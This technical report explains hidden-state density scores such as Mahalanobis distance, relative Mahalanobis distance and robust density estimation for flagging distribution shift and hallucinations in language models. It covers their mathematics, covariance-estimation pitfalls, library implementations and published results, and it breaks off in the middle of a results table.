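# Hidden-state density scores for detecting hallucination and distribution shift in generative language models

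## What hidden-state density scores are and the two jobs they are given

A hidden-state density score measures how unusual a language model's internal vectors are on a piece of text, compared with the vectors the same model produced on a set of reference texts. Developers add these scores to systems such as summarizers, translation models and chat assistants, and treat a high score as a warning. The scores are part of a wider field called uncertainty quantification. The field's practical aim, according to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), is to let a system abstain from a doubtful prediction and pass the input on, for example to a human operator.

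People have tried to use the score both to detect inputs unlike the data the developers prepared the system for and to detect wrong outputs. The evidence is much stronger for the first use than for the second, so it helps to keep them separate from the start.

### Where the vectors come from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first looks up a vector for each token, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small neural network transforms the result. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state, or embedding. The model uses the last token's hidden state from the final layer to compute the probability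 that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the output is complete.

Many summarization and translation systems have two such stacks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input, and the decoder generates the output token by token using the encoder's hidden states. Input and output therefore have separate sets of vectors, and a detector can score either. Most chat models are decoder-only, meaning that a single stack processes the prompt and answer as one sequence, so only position separates the input from the output. Each token's vector depends only on the tokens up to that point. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) brought density scores to summarization and translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, using only encoder-decoder models.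 They expected the method to work on decoder-only models too, but did not try it.

A long article yields hundreds of hidden states per layer, and texts differ in length, so most methods average each text's hidden states into a single vector. Ren and colleagues averaged the encoder's final-layer states over the input tokens and the decoder's final-layer states over the output tokens. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library of uncertainty scores, recommends much the same averages.

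The model computes all these vectors while writing its answer, so the detector only has to save them. "Single pass" here means that one generation is enough, although the decoder runs once for every token it writes. Scoring adds little time. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, timed a score of this type at 40 seconds for the one-off fitting and about three milliseconds at run time. A detector can also score existing text by running the model over the prompt and the answer together. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, did this to score answers that human annotators had labelled years earlier, since fresh answers would no longer have matched the labels.

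### From vectors to a score

The developer first runs the model over reference data, say 10,000 articles of the kind the summarizer should handle, and stores the hidden states. The developer then fits a probability density to them, which is a function with high values where many stored vectors are close together and low values where there are few or none. This density is usually a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. For each new text, the software computes the hidden state and calculates how improbable it is under that density.

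With a Gaussian, this improbability depends only on the Mahalanobis distance (MD), the distance from the reference mean scaled by the reference covariance. The scaling gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference vectors vary little. A refinement, the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), subtracts the same distance measured against a broad background corpus.

The density describes only where the reference vectors lie, so the procedure doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model's answers were right.

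### Two jobs: noticing a shift and noticing an error

Shift detection is the task of identifying examples that come from a different source than the reference data. Testing it only requires labels for which dataset each example came from. Error detection is the task of identifying individual outputs that are wrong, so somebody has to grade the outputs to test it.

Two examples from Ren and colleagues show how detecting distribution shift differs from detecting errors. They trained a summarizer on BBC articles and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For a report on a football manager's transfer plans, it wrote an accurate one-sentence summary, which human raters scored at 0.8 out of 1. For a report on a man who fled from police into a creek, it wrote "All images are copyrighted", which scored 0.2. A perfect shift detector would flag both articles because neither came from the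 BBC, while a perfect error detector would flag only the second.

The same gap appears across whole datasets. The standard measure of detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the translation experiments of Ren and colleagues, RMD on the input distinguished a set of 2014 news sentences from familiar data, the kind the model was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.798. But the model translated the news sentences about as well as the familiar data. Their translations scored higher on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure that runs from 0 to 1 (0.731 against 0.674 for held-out familiar data), and slightly lower on BLEU, an older measure of word overlap (39.8 against 41.8).

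Text from a different source can still resemble the training data. Ren and colleagues also tested legal texts from another collection, which got the best translations of all, with a BLEURT of 0.781. None of the scores they tried distinguished the legal texts from familiar data. The likely reason is that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal set also occurred in the training data, a higher share than for any other test set.

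The opposite case is familiar text with a wrong answer, which is more troubling for anyone hoping to catch false statements. Suppose the reference data consist of short factual questions, and a new question asks in which year a minor politician took office. The model gives the wrong year. The question is of a familiar type and the answer has a familiar form, so there is little reason to expect unusual vectors. In one of their tests, Agnimo and colleagues fitted the densities on 1,000 questions generated from Wikipedia pages and scored answers to 2,000 more of the same kind, so the test contained errors but no deliberate shift. They suggest that hallucinated answers need not be atypical, because they come from the same generator as the good ones.

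Tools made for the second job can also do poorly at the first. Darrin and colleagues used COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, to detect sentences in the wrong language, such as Catalan fed to a Spanish system. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.92 for MD. They concluded that the two tasks can be related but are "still different problems". A density score that is good at one may or may not be useful for the other, depending on the data.

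### What counts as a hallucination

Many of the errors that people most want to catch are hallucinations, a term with several meanings. Agnimo and colleagues follow a recent definition based on the evidence a model should have relied on. An intrinsic hallucination is output that the supplied context does not support, such as a detail in a summary that appears nowhere in the article. An extrinsic hallucination is output not supported by the knowledge the model should have from its training, such as an invented birthplace in answer to a bare question. Neither is quite the same as falsehood, since a true statement still counts as an intrinsic hallucination if the context does not support it.

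A 2023 survey by Ji and others defined intrinsic and extrinsic differently. It called output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. The copyright notice above is intrinsic under the newer definition but extrinsic under this older one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world or make things up about it, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt, the context or sound logic. The rest of this report uses the newer definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic.

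Error detection is also broader than hallucination detection, because an output can be poor without containing anything invented. Examples are a clumsy translation and a summary that misses the main point.

### The scores it competes with

The cheapest rival is sequence likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to its own output. For an output $y$ of $T$ tokens and an input $x$ it is the product of the token probabilities:

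$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Maximum sequence probability (MSP) uses this product as it stands, and a low value signals doubt. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

The difference matters when outputs vary in length. If an output has three tokens with probability 0.7 each, the product is 0.34. If it has ten tokens with probability 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, so the two outputs are almost equally uncertain by MSP. Their perplexities are 1.43 and 1.11, so the shorter output is more uncertain by perplexity.

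Sampling-based detectors generate several answers to one prompt and measure how much they disagree. The best known, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities. The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, even if they are worded differently, and high when they are spread over many meanings. Agnimo and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt, which takes roughly ten times the generation work of a single answer. The method also needs a second model to compare meanings.

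Vashurin and colleagues rate these families by cost and by what they require:

| Family | Computation | Needs data for fitting | Needs access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood (MSP, perplexity) | Low | No | Token probabilities |
| Sampling-based (semantic entropy and others) | High | No | Sampled answers, for some methods also token probabilities |
| Density scores (MD, RMD) | Low | Yes | Hidden states |

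Once fitted, a density score takes about as little compute as likelihood, but anyone who uses a model through a service that returns only text cannot compute it.

### Measuring whether a score ranks outputs well

AUROC requires each case to be either positive or negative. That suits shift detection, but output quality often comes in degrees, and a tester then has to pick a cut-off. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) needs no cut-off. It measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as one discards the outputs with the worst scores, relative to the gain from a perfect ranking.

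Take five answers, three right (quality 1) and two wrong (quality 0). Suppose that a score, from most to least suspicious, ranks them wrong, right, wrong, right, right. Discarding them in that order gives the following average quality among the answers that are left:

| Answers discarded | This score | Perfect ranking | Random order (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
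| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The score gains 0.20 over random order and the perfect ranking gains 0.27, so the PRR is about 0.75. A PRR of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than discarding at random. A negative PRR is worse than random; discarding all three right answers first would give about −1.16. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.83, because the wrong answer looks more suspicious than the right one in five of the six possible pairs.

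Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Five outputs form ten pairs, and if a score and a human rater agree on eight of them, τ is 0.6. Values in this field are usually much lower. On familiar articles, Ren and colleagues found a τ of 0.256 between perplexity (with its sign reversed) and human ratings of the summaries. Ignoring ties, the two agreed on about 63% of pairs.

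### From classifiers to generators

The method comes from image classification. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted one Gaussian to the hidden features of each class of training images, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scored a new image by its MD to the nearest class. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, their detector caught 90.9% of out-of-distribution images, against 45.6% for the best earlier method. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the idea to text classifiers that sort users' requests to a dialog system into a fixed list of intents. On a dataset with 150 intents, MD on the vectors of RoBERTa, a transformer encoder, reached an AUROC of 0.984,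 against 0.971 for the classifier's own top-class probability. Ren and colleagues extended the method to text generation in 2022. Vazhentsev and colleagues followed in 2023, according to *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025).

The last step left the method without class labels, because a summarizer has no list of classes for which to fit separate Gaussians. Ren and colleagues instead fitted one Gaussian to all the training inputs and another to all the reference outputs. Darrin and colleagues regard the lack of classes as a serious loss, because scoring class by class is key to good results in classification. The nearest equivalent in a generator would be to treat each token in the vocabulary as a class, but vocabularies are about a hundred times larger than the usual list of classes.

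A single Gaussian also assumes that the data have one peak, and Darrin and colleagues found that this assumption did not hold for text generators. For example, if half the reference texts are football reports and half are court reports, their vectors may form two clusters with a gap between them. The overall mean then falls in the gap, and a text that lands there gets the lowest score, which marks it as the most typical even though the gap contains no reference texts.

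Typical input is harder to define for chat models because, as Kang and colleagues point out, a prompt sets the task as well as supplying the content. One model may translate, summarize or answer questions depending on the wording, so it has no single kind of ordinary input. Whether an input scores as typical therefore depends on which prompts the developer happened to collect.

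## Fitting a density and computing the score

A developer fits the density once, before the system goes into use, and then scores each new text with a short calculation. With a single Gaussian, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model over $n$ reference texts and save one vector $z_i$ for each, usually an average over its tokens.
2. Compute the mean vector and the covariance matrix of these vectors:

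$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

3. Invert the covariance matrix, and store $\mu$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$.
4. For each new text, compute its vector $z$ in the same way as in step 1, and calculate

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Each vector has $d$ numbers, so the covariance matrix has $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and the other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together. If those other entries are all zero, MD is a sum in which each number's squared deviation from its mean is divided by its variance. A deviation of 3 then adds 9 if the variance is 1, and 18 if the variance is 0.5.

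### MD as a Gaussian density

The formula for MD comes from the Gaussian density, which is

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{-1/2}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\right)$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of how widely the reference vectors spread. Taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{MD}(z)$$

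The first two terms are the same for every text, so ranking texts by MD gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian.

If the Gaussian fits well, each of the $d$ directions adds 1 on average to a familiar text's MD. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, familiar texts therefore average about 4,096, not zero. A raw MD means little unless it is compared with the MDs of other texts, computed with the same model.

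### Subtracting a background distance

Some texts are far from the reference data for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as rare names or odd formatting. RMD is meant to discount this general rarity. The developer fits a second Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to a background corpus such as a broad sample of web text, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

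Writing both distances in terms of their densities, $p$ for the task and $p_0$ for the background, gives

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = 2\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} + \log|\Sigma_0| - \log|\Sigma|$$

So RMD is twice a log-likelihood ratio, plus a constant. It rises as a text becomes more probable under the background density relative to the task density.

An example with three-number vectors shows how the two scores differ. Let the task data have mean (0, 0, 0) and variances 1, 0.25 and 0.5. Let the background have mean (1, 0, 0) and variances 4, 4 and 0.5, with no correlations in either. Point A lies at the task mean, and B and C each lie 3 units away from it:

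| Point | MD | Background MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B = (3, 0, 0) | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| C = (0, 0, 3) | 18 | 18.25 | −0.25 |

C has the highest MD, but it is almost as far from the background data as from the task data, so its RMD is close to zero. B has the highest RMD because it is far from the task data but fairly typical of the background data.

The subtraction can also hide unusual inputs. C has exactly the same RMD as A, the most typical point. In the third direction, the task and the background have the same mean and variance, so any deviation there cancels, however large. A garbled text that resembles neither the task nor ordinary web text could therefore have a low RMD despite a high MD.

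For detecting shifts between ordinary sources of text, the subtraction helped in most of the tests that Ren and colleagues ran. These are their AUROCs for scores on the input:

| Test set | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|
| *Summarizer trained on BBC articles* | | |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.799 | 0.930 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| *English-French translation system* | | |
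| 2014 news sentences | 0.534 | 0.798 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 |
| Legal texts | 0.511 | 0.389 |

The gains are largest where the shift is subtle. MD separated the Reddit stories from BBC articles almost perfectly, but it was close to chance on the 2014 news sentences. The legal texts are the exception. Their AUROC of 0.389 means that RMD usually rated them as more typical of the task than the familiar test data.

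### Why zero is not a natural threshold

Ren and colleagues interpreted a negative RMD as a sign that a text is relatively close to the task data, and a positive one as a sign of shift. However, a text has the same density under both distributions only when its RMD equals $\log|\Sigma_0| - \log|\Sigma|$. In the example, the determinants are 8 and 0.125, so the densities are equal at an RMD of 4.16. Point D = (2, 0, 0) has an MD of 4 and a background MD of 0.25, so its RMD is 3.75. A threshold at zero would mark D as shifted, even though its density is 1.2 times as high under the task as under the background.

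With thousands of dimensions the gap can be much larger. Suppose the two densities have 4,096 dimensions and the same mean, and the background variance is 10% larger in every direction. The equal-likelihood point is then 4,096 × log 1.1, or about 390. Texts from the task would average an RMD of about 372 and texts from the background about 410. The score would separate the two groups well, but a threshold at zero would mark practically all texts from both groups as shifted. A developer has to choose the threshold from scores on held-out data.

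### Squared distances and square roots

Software does not always use the same formula as the paper it follows. Ren and colleagues used squared distances, as above, but LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.relative_mahalanobis_distance* takes the square root of each squared distance before subtracting. Agnimo and colleagues, who checked the code behind the scores in their benchmark, also give formulas with square roots for MD and RMD.

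For MD alone this does not affect the ranking, because a larger square always has a larger root. It changes the threshold, and it changes the result if one averages the distances of several tokens. For RMD the ranking itself can change, because

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{MD}} - \sqrt{\mathrm{MD}_0} = \frac{\mathrm{RMD}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{MD}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{MD}_0}}$$

The difference of roots is the original RMD divided by the sum of the two unsquared distances. It is no longer a log-likelihood ratio plus a constant, and it shrinks for texts that are far from both densities. Point E = (3, 0, 3), which combines the deviations of B and C, shows the effect:

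| Point | MD | Background MD | RMD | Difference of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = (3, 0, 0) | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2.00 |
| D = (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| E = (3, 0, 3) | 27 | 19 | 8 | 0.84 |

E ties with B and ranks above D with squared distances, but ranks below both with roots. The practical effect may be small when all texts lie at similar distances, since the divisor is then nearly constant. Still, Agnimo and colleagues report RMD results for a slightly different score from the one Ren and colleagues proposed.

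### Estimating the covariance from few examples

Step 3 of the procedure fails when there are too few reference texts. For example, if there are 1,000 texts, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers, the vectors can vary in at most 999 independent directions once the mean is subtracted. The covariance matrix therefore has rank at most 999, and the measured variance is exactly zero in at least 3,097 other directions. This means the matrix has no inverse, and MD can't be computed because it divides by the variance.

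This situation is common. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains a hallucination classifier on hidden-state vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on model size. Agnimo and colleagues fitted their densities on 1,000 examples per task, using two models with 4,096 numbers per vector and one with 5,120.

The LM-Polygraph library, which they used without changes, avoids the problem by adding a small number, called jitter, to every diagonal entry of the matrix. According to LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance*, the program starts with a jitter of 10⁻¹⁵ and repeatedly multiplies it by ten, up to 0.1, until none of the matrix's eigenvalues is negative. The eigenvalues are the variances along the matrix's principal directions, so they cannot truly be negative, but rounding can turn a zero into a tiny negative number. The program then computes an ordinary inverse.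 The size of the jitter therefore depends on rounding error and is not tuned for detection.

Another option is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the variances above zero and ignores the remaining directions. Amazon's uncertainty library Fortuna uses the pseudo-inverse (*Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.mahalanobis*). It returns the squared MD, so the same text can get quite different scores from the two libraries.

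Shrinkage is a compromise between the measured covariance and a simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrink}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least $\alpha$ times the average. The developer can set $\alpha$ by hand or use the Ledoit-Wolf method, which uses the data to estimate the $\alpha$ that minimizes the expected squared error between the resulting matrix and the true covariance.

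To compare these remedies, suppose that the task data in the earlier example happened to show no variation in the third direction, although the true variance there is 0.5. The measured variances are then 1, 0.25 and 0:

| Method | MD of B | MD of C |
|---|---|---|
| True variances | 9 | 18 |
| Jitter of 10⁻⁶ | 9 | 9,000,000 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 9 | 0 |
| Shrinkage with $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 9.6 | 216 |

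With the jitter, a deviation in an unobserved direction determines almost all of the score, while the pseudo-inverse ignores it. Shrinkage still overstates how unusual C is, but by a factor of 12, compared with half a million for the jitter.

With 1,000 texts and a small jitter, the 3,097 unobserved directions contribute far more to the score than the other 999. The score then mostly measures how much of a new vector lies outside the space that the reference vectors span. That is a reasonable measure of novelty, but it makes hardly any use of the covariance. RMD is also affected by the program choosing the jitter separately for the task and the background. If it uses 10⁻⁶ for one and 10⁻⁵ for the other, unobserved directions weigh ten times as much in one squared distance as in the other, and RMD no longer cancels general rarity.

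The pseudo-inverse also gives every reference text exactly the same MD if the 1,000 vectors span all 999 possible directions. That MD is $(n-1)^2/n$, or about 998, so the fitted density cannot be used to distinguish typical reference texts from unusual ones.

### Evidence on shrinkage

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (copyright 2023, posted September 2026) measured how much the covariance estimate matters in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained RoBERTa, which produces 768-dimensional vectors, to classify users' requests by intent from only five examples per intent. They used Mahalanobis distance (MD) to detect requests that matched none of the intents.

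In one experiment, the trained model was kept fixed and only the number of vectors used to estimate the covariance varied. The AUROC was 0.850 with 60 vectors and 0.989 with about 30,000. Evidently the model's vectors were good enough, and the poor covariance estimate caused most of the errors. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 vectors, when the covariance matrix still had no inverse, so a reference set can be useful even if it has fewer vectors than dimensions.

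They then compared ways of estimating the covariance from the few examples alone. The diagonal method keeps only the variances and sets all the other entries to zero. The AUROCs are averages over 20 repetitions:

| Dataset | Vectors | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
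| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

Shrinkage helped a great deal with 60 vectors or fewer and very little with 750. With ten examples per intent, CLINC150 had 1,500 vectors, about twice the number of dimensions, and the advantage disappeared (0.961 without correction and 0.960 with shrinkage). All three corrections performed about equally well, even the diagonal method, which discards all information about correlations.

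These results make shrinkage an obvious thing to try for text generators, but they come from classifiers and concern only shift detection. Training a classifier on intents pulls the hidden states of each class into a tight cluster. When Podolskiy and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the full CLINC150 data, the similarity between a request and the centre of its class averaged 0.96, and the similarity between the centres of different classes averaged about 0. A summarizer isn't trained to form such clusters, so the covariance of its hidden states may be harder to estimate from a small sample.

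### More data or fewer dimensions

The most direct remedy is more reference data, which is easy to collect when it needs no labels. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 examples for a summarizer with 1,024-dimensional vectors and 100,000 for a translation model with 512-dimensional vectors.

Having slightly more texts than dimensions is enough to make the matrix invertible, but not enough for an accurate inverse. For Gaussian data, the inverse of the sample covariance is too large on average by a factor of

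$$\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}$$

This factor is 1.11 for the summarizer and 1.005 for the translation model. It would be 5.5 with 5,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions. MDs of new texts grow by the same factor on average.

This is a good reason to fit the task and background densities on the same number of texts, as Ren and colleagues did. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 task texts and 100,000 background texts, again with 4,096 dimensions. The task distances would be 69% too large and the background distances 4% too large. Even if the two corpora had identical distributions, the average RMD would be about 2,700. Worse, a text equally rare under both would get a high RMD, which the subtraction was supposed to prevent.

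The alternative is to reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference vectors vary most, and the developer keeps, say, the first 100. A covariance matrix for 100 dimensions has 5,050 distinct entries, compared with 8.4 million for 4,096 dimensions, and 1,000 texts are enough to make it invertible. *Grounding Probes* also applies PCA before training its classifier. PCA can hurt a density score, though, because it discards the directions in which the reference data vary least. MD gives those directions the most weight, and a shifted text may differ from the reference data only in them.

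### Robust density estimation

Robust density estimation (RDE) combines dimension reduction with a covariance estimate that resists outliers. Agnimo and colleagues attribute it to a 2022 paper by Yoo and others on detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a text classifier. A few strange reference texts, such as empty articles or pages of boilerplate, can inflate an ordinary covariance estimate so much that similar texts later look normal. RDE is meant to exclude these outliers from the estimate.

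The first stage is kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA can only rotate the space and drop directions, whereas kernel PCA works from the similarities between pairs of texts and can follow curved or uneven shapes. The similarity, called a radial basis function kernel, is

$$k(x, y) = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$$

It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The second stage, the minimum covariance determinant method, searches for a large subset of the reference texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means the most compact subset. It estimates the centre $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ from that subset. With $\tilde z$ for the reduced vector, the score is

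$$\mathrm{RDE}(z) = (\tilde z-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde z-\hat\mu)$$

Agnimo and colleagues write this with a square root, which does not affect the ranking.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rde* keeps 100 components. If the search for a compact subset fails, the program tries again with 90% of the texts and finally with all of them. With all the texts included, the estimate is no more robust than an ordinary one. The program only prints a message when this happens, so a developer should check for it.

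Another risk is that kernel PCA maps every text very far from all the reference texts to the same reduced vector, because its similarities to them are all practically zero. RDE then gives the same score to a distant text and one ten times farther away. The distance at which this happens depends on $\gamma$ and the scale of the hidden states. The library uses the default $\gamma$, which is one divided by the number of dimensions.

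The main evidence on RDE for text generation comes from Agnimo and colleagues, who compared how well 46 uncertainty scores detect hallucination or a related failure on 12 combinations of a dataset and a model. RDE was among the five worst scores in 7 of the 12, and MD and RMD were each among the five worst in 10. This difference is consistent with the problem of singular matrices, since RDE inverts a matrix of only 100 dimensions. But RDE still did badly in most cases, so poor covariance estimates probably do not fully explain why density scores detect errors poorly.

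### Densities without a single peak

RDE, like MD, assumes a single centre. In the earlier example of football and court reports, suppose each vector is a single number. The two clusters are equally large, centred at −5 and 5, and each has variance 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters has mean 0 and variance 26. A text at 0, in the gap between the clusters, then gets an MD of 0, while an ordinary court report at 5 gets 0.96.

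A Gaussian mixture avoids this by adding up several Gaussians, each with its own weight $\pi_m$, mean and covariance:

$$p(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

With one component per cluster, the density at 5 is about 134,000 times the density at 0, so the text in the gap gets a much worse score. The class-by-class MD used for classifiers is similar. Without class labels, the fitting procedure has to find the clusters, and the developer has to choose how many to use. Each extra component also needs its own covariance matrix, estimated from only a share of the reference texts. Sharing one matrix across components, keeping only the variances, or applying PCA first makes the estimation manageable.

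A kernel density estimate goes further and places a small bump on every reference text:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

This makes no assumption about the number or shape of the clusters, but it depends heavily on the bandwidth $h$, the width of the bumps. In high dimensions a good value is hard to find. Suppose that the 4,096 numbers in a vector are independent, each with variance 1. The squared distance between two texts averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of only 181, so nearly all pairs of texts are about equally far apart. With $h$ = 1, a reference text whose squared distance is one standard deviation smaller than another's gets e⁹⁰ times the weight, and the score depends on the nearest text alone. With $h$ = 100, the two weights differ by less than 1%, and the score is little more than the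 ordinary distance from the mean. Only bandwidths around 10 give a result between these extremes. Real hidden states are correlated and effectively have fewer dimensions, which reduces the problem in practice but doesn't eliminate it.

The nearest-neighbour distance needs no bandwidth. The score is the distance $r_k$ from the new text to its $k$-th closest reference text, for example the tenth. It is also a density score, because the number of reference texts in a small ball around $z$ gives the estimate

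$$\hat p(z) \approx \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k^{\,d}}$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger $r_k$ means a lower density. In the example with two clusters, a text in the gap is far from every reference text and gets a high score, as it should. On the other hand, the ordinary distance lets the directions with the largest variance dominate, so the developer usually has to rescale the vectors first. The detector must also keep all the reference vectors, where MD needs only a mean and a matrix.

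The benchmark of Agnimo and colleagues includes no kernel, nearest-neighbour or mixture density on hidden states, so its poor results for density scores do not show whether these more flexible densities would work better. Two of its methods, semantic density and kernel language entropy, have misleadingly similar names and also use kernels, but they are sampling-based detectors that compare the meanings of several sampled answers.

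Related evidence for mixtures comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Anatomy of a Lie*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a Gaussian mixture to hallucination-free answers and used the negative log-density of a new answer as its hallucination score. On yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in a picture, their method beat all the baselines, including a supervised classifier with an average AUROC of 0.791 over four models. But they fitted the mixture to only three computed quantities per answer, two entropies and a measure of how much the image influenced the answer directly. The covariance is easy to estimate in three dimensions, and the choice of quantities already reflects ideas about how such errors arise. The result supports scoring errors by density, but it leaves open whether a mixture would work on thousands of raw hidden-state dimensions.

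## Scoring the input or the output

A developer can compute a density score from a model's input text or its output text. Ren and colleagues tried both on a summarizer and a translator. Neither was consistently better, and later studies have reported different results.

### The two vectors and their densities

For an input of $L$ tokens with final-layer encoder states $h_i$, and an output of $T$ tokens with final-layer decoder states $g_t$, the averaged vectors described earlier are

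$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

RMD needs a task density and a background density for each embedding, so there are four Gaussians to fit. Ren and colleagues used these texts:

| Embedding | Task density | Background density |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Training inputs | Web text |
| Output | Human-written summaries or translations from the training data | The model's own outputs for web text |

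For the task output density, the decoder processes a human-written summary as if it had just generated it, and the developer saves the hidden states. Ren and colleagues used C4, a web corpus, as the background for the summarizer. Because C4 has no summaries, they ran the summarizer on its pages and saved the hidden states from the outputs.

They also saw an advantage in this, because a model tends to write worse text on unfamiliar pages, so the background density partly describes its failures. For example, if the summarizer responds to many web pages with "All images are copyrighted", that sentence is typical of the background and untypical of BBC summaries, so it gets a high RMD even though it is fluent English.

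The task density describes human writing, but every new output is machine-written, so even a good summary of a familiar article may lie some distance from the reference mean. This hardly matters for ranking, because it affects all outputs, but a developer should set the threshold using scores of generated outputs, not of the references.

### The experiments of Ren and colleagues

For the summarizer, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a transformer built for summarization, on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They fitted each density on 10,000 examples. They counted articles from other news publishers as a near shift, and Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues as far shifts.

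For translation they trained a transformer on WMT15, a collection of English-French sentence pairs, and fitted each density on 100,000 examples. The background came from ParaCrawl, a set of sentence pairs from the web. These are the AUROCs against held-out familiar data:

| Test set | Perplexity | Input MD | Input RMD | Output MD | Output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summarization, near shift* | | | | | |
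| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| *Summarization, far shift* | | | | | |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum threads | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
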